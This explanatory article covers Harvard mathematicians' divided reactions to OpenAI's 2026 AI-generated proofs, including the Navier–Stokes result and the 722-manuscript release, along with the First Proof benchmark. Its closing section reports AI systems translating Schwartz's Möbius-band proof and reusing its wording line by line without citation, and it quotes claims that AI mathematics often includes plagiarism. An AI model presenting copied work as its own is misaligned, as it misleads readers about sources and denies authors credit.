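# Harvard mathematicians divided over AI after OpenAI's 2026 mathematics results

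## What did OpenAI release, and what did the Harvard Crimson report?

In the autumn of 2026, a run of announcements by OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, prompted disagreement among Harvard University mathematicians about how far artificial intelligence (AI) should go in their subject. In September OpenAI published a solution, found by one of its unreleased AI models, to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids. In October it published 722 AI-written manuscripts on other unsolved questions. On 21 October the Harvard Crimson, the university's student newspaper, reported on the reaction among Harvard's mathematicians in *Harvard Mathematicians Divided Over AI’s Role in Research and Teaching*, for which Tang and Zhao (2026) interviewed a dozen of them.

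Those mathematicians work in two neighbouring institutions at Harvard. The mathematics department employs the professors, teaches undergraduates and trains doctoral students. The Center of Mathematical Sciences and Applications (CMSA) is a research centre that works with the department.

### Open problems, proofs and Lean

An open problem is a precisely stated mathematical question that nobody has yet answered with a proof. A proof is a chain of reasoning from accepted facts to a conclusion, in which no step allows exceptions. For example, any two even numbers can be written as 2a and 2b, where a and b are whole numbers. Their sum is 2(a + b), which is twice a whole number and therefore even. This argument covers every pair of even numbers, which checking examples could never do. Research proofs work the same way, but they can run to hundreds of pages and leave many small steps to the reader.

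A disproof can also settle a problem. If the question is whether something always holds, one proven exception (a counterexample) is enough. The Navier–Stokes problem ended this way.

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A person or an AI model first has to rewrite the theorem and its proof in Lean, which mathematicians call formalization. If the computer accepts the result, the proof establishes the statement as written in Lean. A person still has to read that statement and decide whether it expresses the original question. This is usually much less work than reading the proof, because the statement may be a few lines long and the proof thousands.

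### The order of events

Accounts of the September announcement differ on dates, but OpenAI's own publications settle them. OpenAI released the Navier–Stokes proof on 8 September with *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). A day later, that announcement still contained no count of other solved problems. On 21 September, thirteen days after the proof, OpenAI wrote that the same model "has now resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems". This sentence appeared in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, a statement about the nine unpaid mathematicians who had agreed to advise on the release of the results. It links to a passage on open problems that OpenAI evidently added to the Navier–Stokes announcement after 9 September, so anyone who opens that announcement now could easily conclude that both claims date from the same day.

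The accounts also differ on when the work began. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI deployed its agents on 28 August and solved the problem within 88 hours. OpenAI says it began training the model on 28 August and started on the problem on 1 September. The 88-hour figure fits OpenAI's version better. It is a little under four days, which leads from 1 September to 5 September, the date OpenAI gives for the proof. Agents that started on 28 August would have finished by 1 September.

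| Date (2026) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 28 August | OpenAI begins training a new internal model |
| 1 September | OpenAI sets the model to work on the open Millennium Prize problems |
| 5 September | The model's agents reach a proof for Navier–Stokes |
| 6 September | The Lean check of the proof is complete |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes the proof and its formalization |
| 17–18 September | Mathematicians meet at Harvard to discuss AI and PhD education |
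| 21 September | OpenAI announces "more than 100" further solved problems |
| 6 October | OpenAI publishes 722 manuscripts |
| 21 October | The Crimson publishes its article |

OpenAI had already published an AI-generated disproof of Paul Erdős's conjecture about distances between points in May, and on 1 August it released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results in fields from geometry to cryptography. The autumn results were more numerous and concerned more famous problems.

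### The Navier–Stokes problem and its solution

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves under pressure, internal friction (viscosity) and outside forces. The problem asks whether a three-dimensional fluid that starts out moving smoothly must keep moving smoothly for ever, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. Mathematicians call this a singularity, or a "blow-up".

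No real fluid can move infinitely fast, so a singularity marks a point where the equations stop describing the fluid. Engineers and forecasters use these equations for aircraft and weather, and they work well in practice, but that didn't settle whether they can fail in principle. In 1934 the French mathematician Jean Leray proved that solutions exist in a generalized sense, but the proof left open whether they stay smooth. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. Six of the seven were still unsolved when OpenAI made its announcement, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

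For a fluid of constant density, in suitable units, the main equation reads:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f

Here u is the velocity of the fluid at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f the outside force. The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid and the right side is the sum of the forces on it, so the equation is Newton's second law applied to a fluid. A second equation, ∇ · u = 0, means the fluid does not compress.

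The Clay Institute's formulation contains four statements, A to D, and a proof of any one counts as a solution. A and B assert that a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth. C and D assert that breakdown can occur, and they allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. The two statements in each pair differ in the kind of space the fluid fills. OpenAI's model proved C and D. In its solution, a smooth force acts on a fluid that begins at rest, and the fluid's speed becomes infinite after a finite time even though its total energy stays finite. The proof did not by itself decide what happens to a fluid with no outside force.

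The solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into an ever longer and thinner thread. The shrinking core spins faster and faster, but so little fluid remains in it that the energy stays finite. Anyone can write down a motion that blows up, put it into the equation above and solve for f, the force that would produce it. In general that force blows up too, and the Clay Institute's rules exclude such forces. OpenAI's model had to find a motion in which acceleration, pressure and viscosity all grow without bound but cancel so exactly that the remaining force is smooth.

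According to OpenAI, the search used agents, which are copies of the model that work through a task on their own, run code and send each other messages. Different groups of agents received different versions of the question, so some tried to prove A or B while others tried to prove C or D. The list also included several easier problems, one of which was the same blow-up question for the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents settled that question, for a fluid with no outside force, in about 50 hours. OpenAI's staff took this as a sign that the agents could also solve Navier–Stokes, so they moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler result to start from. They also used a coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof had about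 10,000 agents running at once.

Work on the problem produced about 130 billion tokens (the word fragments in which a language model writes), and the formalization took another 17 hours with a different model, GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". OpenAI did not claim the prize. The credit controversy concerns two mathematicians who had been working on closely related problems, one of them with OpenAI's tools.

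### The October release in numbers

OpenAI released the second and much larger body of work on 6 October, announcing it in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The company put the manuscripts and Lean formalizations of many of the proofs in a public repository on GitHub, a website for sharing code and documents. The announcement contains almost no totals, so most of them come from the repository and from the people who went through it.

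TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, published 722 manuscripts, and sorted them into 372 groups, or result families. Each family deals with one problem or a close cluster of problems. Families contain about two manuscripts on average (722 ÷ 372 ≈ 1.9), so they are a better basis than manuscripts for estimating the success rate. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9.3%, or roughly one family for every eleven problems attempted. This rate is approximate because a family that covers a cluster may answer more than one of the 4,000 problems.

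Not every family contains a full solution. OpenAI says the 372 results "either resolve or make substantial progress on" open problems, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI classed 63% of the families, about 234, as fully solved. In another 27%, about 100 families, the model solved only special cases, meaning that it proved the claim under extra conditions. About 37 families fall under neither heading. The full solutions make up a little under 6% of everything the model attempted.

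The success rate of 6%, or 9%, was on questions that specialists had failed to answer, some of them for decades. Settling even one of the better-known ones would have made a human mathematician's reputation. Leech and colleagues call the result "insanely impressive", but also point out that OpenAI had earlier reported a success rate of 45%. The rate depends heavily on which problems are included, so comparing the two figures may be of little use in judging whether the model got better or worse.

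The families also vary in how much of their proofs a computer has checked. At release, 42% came with a complete Lean proof, which is about 156 families if that share refers to families. The rest came with only a written proof or with a formalization of part of the argument, and OpenAI promised to add more formalizations as it obtained them. Leech and colleagues counted three proofs that OpenAI had withdrawn by 10 October and fourteen that had needed repairs.

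One result in the release is a 199-page manuscript on the Riemann zeta function, which has been central to the study of prime numbers since the nineteenth century. How regularly the primes are spaced depends on where this function equals zero. The zeros that matter all lie in a strip of the complex plane where the real part of the input is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved at the time, is that they all have real part 1/2. Earlier mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a thin, narrowing region at the edge of the strip. OpenAI's model proved that no zeros have real part greater than 7/8, and by symmetry none have real part less than 1/8, so a quarter of the strip is empty. It follows that the number of primes below x differs from the predicted number by at most about x^(7/8). For x = 10^80, that is an error of around 10^70, compared with around 10^40 under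 the Riemann hypothesis. The proof came with a full formalization, and the statement that readers need to check by eye is nine lines long.

The other goes back to a list of problems that David Hilbert drew up in 1900. It concerns equations built from whole numbers and unknowns by addition and multiplication, such as y² = x³ − 2. The question is whether a computer program could decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no program can do this for solutions in whole numbers. The question stayed open for solutions in fractions until the October release, which contains a 62-page proof that no program can do it for those either. The proof relies on two other results from the same release, so checking it means working through three manuscripts.

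The release differs most sharply from the September proof in how much computation each result took. OpenAI said the average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive consumer service. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reported that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech and colleagues convert the three hours, very roughly, into 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. Even at 20 million tokens per result, the Navier–Stokes proof used as many tokens as about 6,500 average October results.

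The zeta function result did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues suspect that it took far more computing than the three-hour average. That average also may not include failed attempts. Since about 3,600 of the 4,000 problems are missing from the release, the computing for the whole campaign was probably well above 372 times three hours.

The figure of 719 "solved problems" for this release is doubtful. It does not appear in OpenAI's announcement of 6 October. It most likely comes from subtracting the three withdrawn proofs from the 722 manuscripts, but this is a guess, and it assumes that each withdrawal removed exactly one manuscript. The repository was also changing in other ways, since at least one of its manuscripts is dated 7 October, a day after the release. Whatever its origin, a figure that large can only be a count of manuscripts, because it is nearly twice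 the number of result families and about three times the number that OpenAI called fully solved.

### The Crimson article

Tang and Zhao published their article fifteen days after the October release, but they mention neither the release nor the number 719. They present the Navier–Stokes solution as the occasion for the article. They cautiously describe it as "what it said was a solution", although the proof had passed its Lean check more than six weeks earlier.

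The dozen people they interviewed were faculty, researchers and lecturers in mathematics at Harvard. Seven appear by name.

| Name | Post | What the reported remarks concern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Melanie Matchett Wood | Professor; member of the Advisory Group that counsels AI companies | Human understanding of mathematics |
| Ahsan Z. Khan | Research associate, CMSA | Whether the origin of a result matters |
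| Lorenzo Riva | Lecturer, CMSA | Authors' control over the use of their papers |
| Tomer M. Schlank | Professor of mathematics | AI as a research aid, and the motives of AI companies |
| Michał P. Szachniewicz | Benjamin Peirce Fellow, mathematics department | Routine tasks, and talking with colleagues |
| Brendan A. Kelly | Director of the Introductory Math Program | Teaching in the first courses |
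| Laura G. DeMarco | Director of undergraduate studies, mathematics department | The community of mathematicians |

The people quoted hold different roles. Wood and Schlank are professors, Szachniewicz holds a fixed-term post for early-career mathematicians, and Kelly and DeMarco run parts of the teaching programme and speak mostly about students. When the article appeared, Wood was also one of the nine members of the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, whose first task was to advise OpenAI on how to publish the October results. The article quotes no undergraduates and none of the doctoral students whose training is in question.

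Tang and Zhao do not report how they chose the dozen or how many took each side. They write of "some" and "others", and the five unnamed people could belong to either group. The word "divided" in the headline is therefore the reporters' judgement of what they heard, and readers cannot tell from it what proportion of the department holds each view.

The omission of the October release matters more for how to read the quotations. Tang and Zhao do not date their interviews, so some of the people quoted may have spoken before 6 October and others after it. In the article, they discuss a single celebrated proof, which cost millions of dollars and came with a complete formalization, and the general habits of AI companies and AI tools. None of the seven comments there on the hundreds of cheaper proofs released on one day, more than half of which lacked a complete Lean check.

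## Does it matter who found a proof, or whether people understand it?

Ahsan Khan, the CMSA research associate, told the Crimson that once someone has given you the equations of general relativity, Albert Einstein's theory of gravity, "it doesn't really matter whether it was Einstein or Hilbert or ChatGPT". David Hilbert was working on the same equations in late 1915, and historians have long argued about how to divide the credit. By contrast, Melanie Matchett Wood, the professor who sits on the Advisory Group, told the Crimson that AI should increase human understanding, and that mathematicians should not give up their knowledge and "let it only be stored in machines".

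### What each argument establishes

Khan's remark is an argument by example. Written out in steps, it runs roughly like this:

1. Whether a mathematical statement is true does not depend on who states it.
2. What matters most about a result is whether it is true.
3. So it matters little whether a person or an AI model produced it.

Wood's argument starts from a different place:

1. The purpose of mathematics is to increase human understanding.
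2. Knowledge that exists only in a machine adds nothing to human understanding.
3. So mathematicians should use AI where it helps them understand, and should not let it do their understanding for them.

Khan is right that truth does not depend on the discoverer, and with a proof formalized in Lean, readers no longer have to trust the author's care or reputation. But his example does not show that understanding is unnecessary. Einstein's equations fit on one line, and they became valuable because physicists learned to solve them and test the solutions against observations. The "you" who hears the equations in Khan's example is already someone who can do this.

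Khan's example is also about equations, while the dispute is about proofs. The equations of general relativity are valuable in themselves. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, who has worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, wrote on 3 September, five days before OpenAI's announcement, that the problem "is not important for its direct physical application", since engineers and forecasters already know how well their simulations work (Tao, 2026). If Tao is right, most of the value of a solution had to come from the ideas in the proof, and knowing only that the statement is true is worth much less here than in Khan's example.

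Wood's argument depends heavily on its opening claim about the purpose of mathematics, which some mathematicians reject, but it doesn't require the discoverer to be human. Khan is talking about who finds a proof and Wood about whether people understand it, so a proof that a model finds and people then learn to explain would satisfy both. They would have to disagree only about a proof that is certainly correct but that nobody understands, and Tang and Zhao report nothing from Khan about that case.

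### Thurston's essay

The best-known defence of Wood's opening claim is William Thurston's 1994 paper *On proof and progress in mathematics*. Thurston was replying to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who in 1993 had asked mathematicians to keep speculation clearly apart from rigorous proof. Jaffe was a Harvard professor, and later led the Clay Mathematics Institute when it created the Millennium Prizes. He and Quinn had given Thurston's work on the possible shapes of three-dimensional spaces as one example of insufficient proof.

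Thurston thought that the usual question, how mathematicians prove theorems, assumes that progress consists of proving them. He asked instead how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics. The essay's main evidence is the reaction to the proof of the four-colour theorem, according to which four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1976 proof caused controversy because it relied on a huge computer calculation. Thurston thought people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and that few seriously doubted it or the calculation. He saw the same desire for understanding in people new to computers, who print the first 10,000 primes and then find that they didn't really want the list.

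The essay also explains why a formal proof can leave readers without understanding. Thurston lists seven ways to think about the derivative, among them the slope of a graph, the speed of a moving object and the best straight-line approximation near a point. Mathematicians constantly switch between these ways of thinking. The differences largely disappear once they are translated into precise definitions, so a student who has only the definition lacks most of what an expert knows. A Lean file is the extreme case because it records the full logic of a proof without any of these ways of thinking about it.

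Mathematicians therefore pass on much of this knowledge in conversation. Thurston observed that one specialist can often explain a significant new proof to another in minutes, with gestures, drawings and questions, while the same proof takes an hour in a lecture and hours or days to read as a paper of 15 or 20 pages. In a 2010 post, reprinted in *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019), he wrote, "Mathematics only exists in a living community of mathematicians that spreads understanding". On this view, a proof in a repository is hardly part of mathematics until someone can explain it.

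Thurston's essay calls for caution because he was defending work that Jaffe and Quinn had criticized. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote the essay often forget this context. Thurston also partly assumes his answer by describing mathematicians as "those humans who advance human understanding of mathematics", a definition he admits sounds almost circular. Someone who thinks the aim of mathematics is true answers has no reason to accept it. The four-colour episode is better evidence because it shows what mathematicians still wanted when they had a correct proof but no explanation.

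Jaffe and Quinn, in *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”* (1994), objected that Thurston had avoided the issue of whether the written record was reliable. At the time, mathematicians often understood a proof before they had checked it. Thurston's own example was Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts believed because of its main ideas long before anyone could check the details. It did have a gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired in 1994. OpenAI's proof was checked first, with a computer accepting every step two days before outside specialists saw the paper. A Lean proof provides nearly everything Jaffe and Quinn asked for, but almost none of the understanding Thurston wanted.

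### From scarce proofs to abundant ones

In a lecture on 24 July at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia, Tao worked out what this could mean if proofs become easy to produce. Tao spoke of "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices", Howlett reported in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* (2026). Tao published a written version in August as *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026).

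The essay divides problem-solving into five stages: finding a proof, checking it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and working it into the standard theory that students learn. Mathematicians named only the first as a goal, because the rest tended to follow. A hard problem usually needed a new technique, which people then studied, taught and wrote textbooks about. Counting solved problems was therefore a reasonable way to measure the other stages too. Tao worries about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

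AI speeds up finding proofs and, with Lean, much of the checking. The later stages depend on the attention of experts, which is not growing, so proofs pile up. Tao calls this "proof indigestion". By August, a website that collects Paul Erdős's problems already had dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert had volunteered to check. The October release fits this account. More than half of it had no complete formalization on the day it appeared, so those proofs still had to be checked, and no one had begun explaining them.

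Better AI writing may help readers less than it seems. Human proofs usually contain signs of difficulty, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, that show readers where to slow down. Tao thinks an AI model can remove these signs and leave a text that is "easy to read and hard to learn from". He is more confident about the final stage, where he expects AI to help least. That stage also produced the material the models learned from.

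*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published three days after the Navier–Stokes proof came out, contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Curtis McMullen of Harvard, who won the medal in 1998, signed it. So at least one more Harvard professor is close to Wood's position, although the Crimson article does not mention McMullen.

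The medallists describe famous problems as landmarks. Solving one used to be a sure sign of new insight, which other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify until a graduate student could learn it from a textbook. They write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and that the mass production of true-or-false answers "could destroy fertile ground". They accept that AI could speed up genuine study, but object to companies that use mathematical problems as a benchmark and rush to announce solutions.

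The claim about fertile ground is a prediction, and the declaration gives no example of a field where this has already happened. Tao had raised a more specific version on 3 September, fearing that a mostly AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes could arrive in a form that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". The reasoning is that an open problem attracts people and ideas, and an unreadable solution removes the attraction without supplying the ideas. Three months of follow-up work now provide evidence on whether that happened.

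### Replies to the case for understanding

Timothy Gowers of Cambridge, also a Fields medallist, agreed with much of the declaration but refused to sign it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum from mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps them do so, to those who want understanding and value problems as a way to get it. He does not want to tell a large part of the profession, himself included, that its temperament is wrong. This is a serious objection to Wood's opening claim if she means it to cover all of mathematics.

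It is less helpful to Khan, though. Gowers says he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about age eleven by writing out the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those differences. He failed, but he learned something about sequences that he later understood much better because of the attempt. Even a committed problem-solver gets much of the benefit from working on the problem, and a finished answer from a machine doesn't provide that.

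The strongest reply in Khan's favour concerns people who only apply a result. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, another AI company, used an internal model to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the Riemann hypothesis to a family of related functions. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the proof as "enormous" and written only in Lean. Almost nobody can have understood it yet, but it is already useful. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller devised a test for prime numbers whose reliability depended on this hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, a number n that passes the test for every base up to about 2(ln n)² is certainly prime. For a 300-digit number this means just under a million rounds, which a computer can manage. A programmer who runs the test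 relies on the hypothesis being true but does not need to understand its proof.

The mathematician Henry Cohn disputes how far this kind of use can go. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), he argues that understanding and usefulness are inseparable, because people who lack understanding can't work out what to ask. For example, someone who wanted to know whether a fluid left to itself can blow up, and who heard in September that AI had "solved Navier–Stokes", would have been misled, because OpenAI's proof uses an outside force. This objection doesn't apply to Miller's test, because a mathematician had already worked out exactly which statement the test needed. So Cohn seems right about new questions, while Khan's view holds up where someone has already framed the question well.

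Others reply that the explanation can come later. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that "it may take a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces, just as it can with human work. His example is the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof thousands of pages long that no individual can fully absorb. In an older example, Niels Henrik Abel proved in the 1820s that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree, and Évariste Galois then explained why. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that Abel's proof is now essentially forgotten, while Galois's ideas transformed algebra.

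These cases show that explanation can follow a proof, but each involved people who wanted to supply it. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who is relatively enthusiastic about AI, regards a lack of such people as the main risk. In *A beginning for mathematics* (2026), Litt imagines a machine that answers the most important open questions and writes beautiful explanations. People would still have to learn the mathematics to understand it. Litt concludes that human mathematicians would be needed more, but that their institutions could fail to support the work.

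### What mathematicians learned from the Navier–Stokes proof

Two weeks after OpenAI published the proof, specialists had learned very little from it. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that few mathematicians believed the 166-page paper was wrong, but several found it virtually unreadable. James Maynard of Oxford found it "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the paper. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that it does not distinguish the important parts from the routine ones, which is similar to Tao's point about missing traces of difficulty. "As of today, the paper doesn't teach us much," Gómez-Serrano said, but he expected that it could help the field after serious rewriting.

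Some of these mathematicians had a stake in the matter. Maynard had signed the medallists' declaration. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who called the paper "terribly written", had been working on the same problem with Alpöge when OpenAI announced its solution. Gómez-Serrano uses AI in research, so that verdict is harder to attribute to general hostility to AI.

Buckmaster and Alpöge also released a proof in September, showing that the viscosity-free Euler equations can blow up under a smooth outside force. It too contained a good deal of AI work, and Buckmaster admitted to NPR that it was not very well written either, but he could explain it. On 8 September Tao (2026) reported having learned some of the key ideas over the phone, and summarized the strategy in a few sentences. The construction starts with a smooth flow and repeatedly adds small, rapidly varying ripples. The larger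 motion amplifies each set of ripples exponentially until they dominate the flow and amplify the next, finer set in the same way.

This is almost exactly what Thurston described, an explanation passing from one specialist to another in conversation. It also complicates Khan's argument, because who finds a proof can greatly affect how soon others understand it, even though it doesn't affect whether the theorem is true. Tao raised the same point about Alpöge's Riemann proof, which "at least" has a human author to ask. OpenAI's model was unreleased, so outside mathematicians couldn't question it.

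Other mathematicians were using OpenAI's theorem by the end of September. *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (2026) starts from any smooth flow, brings the fluid to rest inside a small ball, and inserts a shrunken copy of a flow that blows up. Shrinking the copy by a factor of ε makes its force stronger by 1/ε³, but the force acts on a volume smaller by ε³ and for a time shorter by ε², so the total force over space and time shrinks as ε². Forces that cause blow-up therefore lie arbitrarily close to forces that don't, if closeness is measured by this kind of total rather than by the peak. The construction relies on the blow-up staying inside a bounded region, which is part of OpenAI's theorem, and seems to need little from the other 166 pages. This supports Khan's view, since here even mathematicians could build on a result largely by trusting it.

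Some people also worked with the details of the proof early on. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) rewrites the core of OpenAI's vortex in coordinates that shrink with it, and uses them to re-examine a known solution for flow between porous walls. This was a modest use of one part of the construction, but it appeared in the same month as the complaints that people learned nothing from OpenAI's paper.

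The larger change came on 27 November, eighty days after OpenAI's release, when Lei and Ren's *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026) gave a self-contained proof of the same theorem. OpenAI's version removes its remaining errors through an infinite series of corrections, which Lei and Ren replace with a finite construction. They also redesign the flow outside the core, which makes three stages of the original unnecessary. This partly answers Gómez-Serrano, because nobody can safely delete a stage without knowing what it was for. A separate two-part reworking, which ends with *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026), first builds the shrinking core and then uses oscillating pulses to correct the remaining error.

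Lei and Ren also learned that the force in their construction fades to nothing at the place and time of the singularity, so the last moments before blow-up are almost unforced. By taking a moment shortly before blow-up as the new starting time and rescaling, they obtain a fluid that is already moving and needs only a very small force to blow up.

A week earlier Alpöge and Buckmaster had released a proof for the Navier–Stokes equations without external force. It shows that smooth motion can break down in this case too, which settles the version of the question that OpenAI's result had left open. Using AI heavily, they computed an approximate flow that repeats the same pattern on smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. With Matei Coiculescu, they also published a proof for the Euler equations without force. Both proofs come with Lean formalizations.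 Tao considers the Euler proof ready for people to read, but thinks the Navier–Stokes proof still needs a proper write-up, though its strategy is broadly clear.

The unforced proof is weak evidence that OpenAI's paper was useful, because Tao describes its strategy as one of the routes that experts already expected to work. *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026), an October paper on fluid seeping through porous material, is also weak evidence. It discusses Alpöge and Buckmaster's September constructions among its predecessors. The simplified proofs are much better evidence because they prove OpenAI's own theorem.

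The autumn's papers count against Tao's fear that an AI solution would spoil Navier–Stokes as a source of further work. They also support Nguyen's reply, since the village of specialists did turn up, though it was unusually well prepared. Martin Hairer, another signatory of the declaration, told NPR that everyone had expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem to be solved, which meant that many specialists already had the right tools and a strong reason to read 166 difficult pages. Most of the 372 result families in the October release concern questions with far fewer people waiting for the answer.

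## Can AI-written proofs meet the standards of scholarship?

A specialist who wants to build on a new proof needs to know which earlier work it relies on, what its main idea is, and whom to ask when a step looks wrong. Some of the mathematicians Tang and Zhao interviewed said that AI-written proofs lack citations and explanations and are hard to evaluate. Wood had made a fuller complaint on 21 September, the day the Advisory Group announced its existence. In an interview for The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026), Wood said that the mathematics AI systems produce "often includes plagiarism", fails to present ideas clearly, comes without a record of the whole scientific process, and usually has no human willing to take responsibility for it.

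Wood also thought that some of this output could move mathematics forward. Because the charges are about what "often" or "usually" happens, a few notorious cases can't settle them. Refereeing all 722 manuscripts in the October release would take an enormous number of specialists. The best measurements so far come from a much smaller test that Wood's Harvard colleague Lauren Williams helped found.

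### First Proof

First Proof tests AI systems on research problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published, so the systems cannot look up the answers. Williams runs it with Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, Nikhil Srivastava of Berkeley and Rachel Ward of the University of Texas at Austin. The test covers only part of what mathematicians do, because it starts from a precise question. According to *First Proof* (2026), the paper that introduced the project in February, most of the important work in modern research lies in finding out what the question is.

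In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe how they chose the problems for the June round. They asked mathematicians for problems with a complete proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared online. Contributors agreed not to work for AI companies during the project, and not to discuss their problem with any AI system that might keep the text. A specialist checked each human proof, and the contributors then tried their problems on several public models for up to 30 minutes. Two problems dropped out because their answers followed quickly from existing papers. The models failed on all ten that remained, so the test was probably a little harder for AI than an ordinary sample of research questions.

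The organizers ran the AI systems themselves to make sure nobody helped them. Each system had 24 hours for all ten problems. The four systems were OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 Pro and three harnesses built by university teams. A harness is software that calls an AI model many times and makes it check and revise its work. Thirty specialists then met at CMSA for two days to grade 39 solutions. Two or three graders read each solution without knowing which system had written it. In *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, Howlett (2026) quotes Williams calling this work "kind of a painful, thankless task".

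A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Referees considered a revision minor if they would trust a specialist to fix the gap without checking the correction.

| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longest human proof | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the AI systems | The participants | First Proof | First Proof |
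| Grading | Informal online discussion | One verdict per solution | Separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution |
| Best system | No official score | 6 or 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| OpenAI's model without a harness | No official score | 4 or 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

In the February pilot, the organizers published the problems, let anyone try them for a week and then released the human solutions. They did not grade the attempts and could not verify how much help the systems had. Howlett describes the results as mixed, with the AI companies' internal systems doing far better than their public ones.

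The June scores are ranges because some solutions fell close to the pass mark. The best system, ProofCouncil, came from teams at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University. It used the same ChatGPT model that OpenAI entered, but could also draw on other companies' models when it got stuck. The time people had spent on a problem did not reliably predict whether the systems could solve it. One system solved a problem about random processes that had taken the contributors four to five weeks, and its new approach impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on a geometry problem that had taken Larry Guth of MIT about two weeks of part-time work.

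The October round penalized wrong answers more heavily. Scores for correctness ran from −1 to 1 and a blank answer scored zero, so an incorrect proof could score lower than no answer. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this scoring counts the burden of reading a bad proof as part of the result. It also warns against combining the June and October rounds into a single success rate, since the problems and the scoring changed.

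ProofCouncil got nine of the ten problems right and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working without a harness, got seven, according to the results listed in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Another university harness, MerLean, got four. Anthropic's entry, Siege, got three and declined to answer five. Humanize, which runs on a Chinese model that anyone can download, got none. According to First Proof's announcement of the results (2026), the ten problems cost $36 with GPT-6 Astra and $1,888 with ProofCouncil, so ProofCouncil cost about 52 times as much for two more correct answers.

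Anthropic and OpenAI both gave First Proof unrestricted donations, though the organizers ran the tests and published the solutions, referee reports and logs. A more important limit is that First Proof tests only publicly available models. The unreleased model behind the October release did not take part, so the scores are indirect evidence about OpenAI's manuscripts.

### Missing credit

The clearest case of copying involves a problem about Möbius bands from First Proof's June round. If you give a strip of paper a half twist and join its ends, you get a Möbius band. A short, wide strip won't bend far enough, and Richard Schwartz of Brown University recently proved that the strip must be more than √3 (about 1.73) times as long as it is wide. For First Proof, Schwartz rewrote the question in terms of flat triangles that may stretch and shrink, so that nobody could apply the published theorem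 directly. A solver had to either find a new proof or recognize that Schwartz's paper was relevant and translate its argument.

Three systems solved the problem, all by translating Schwartz's argument. Several solutions reused phrasing from the paper, in places line by line. They also reused its terminology and the letters B, T, D and H that label its diagrams and formulas. None of these solutions cited it. Abouzaid and colleagues wrote that they would have flagged such a solution for plagiarism if a human had written it. The harnesses included steps for checking citations, but those steps failed here.

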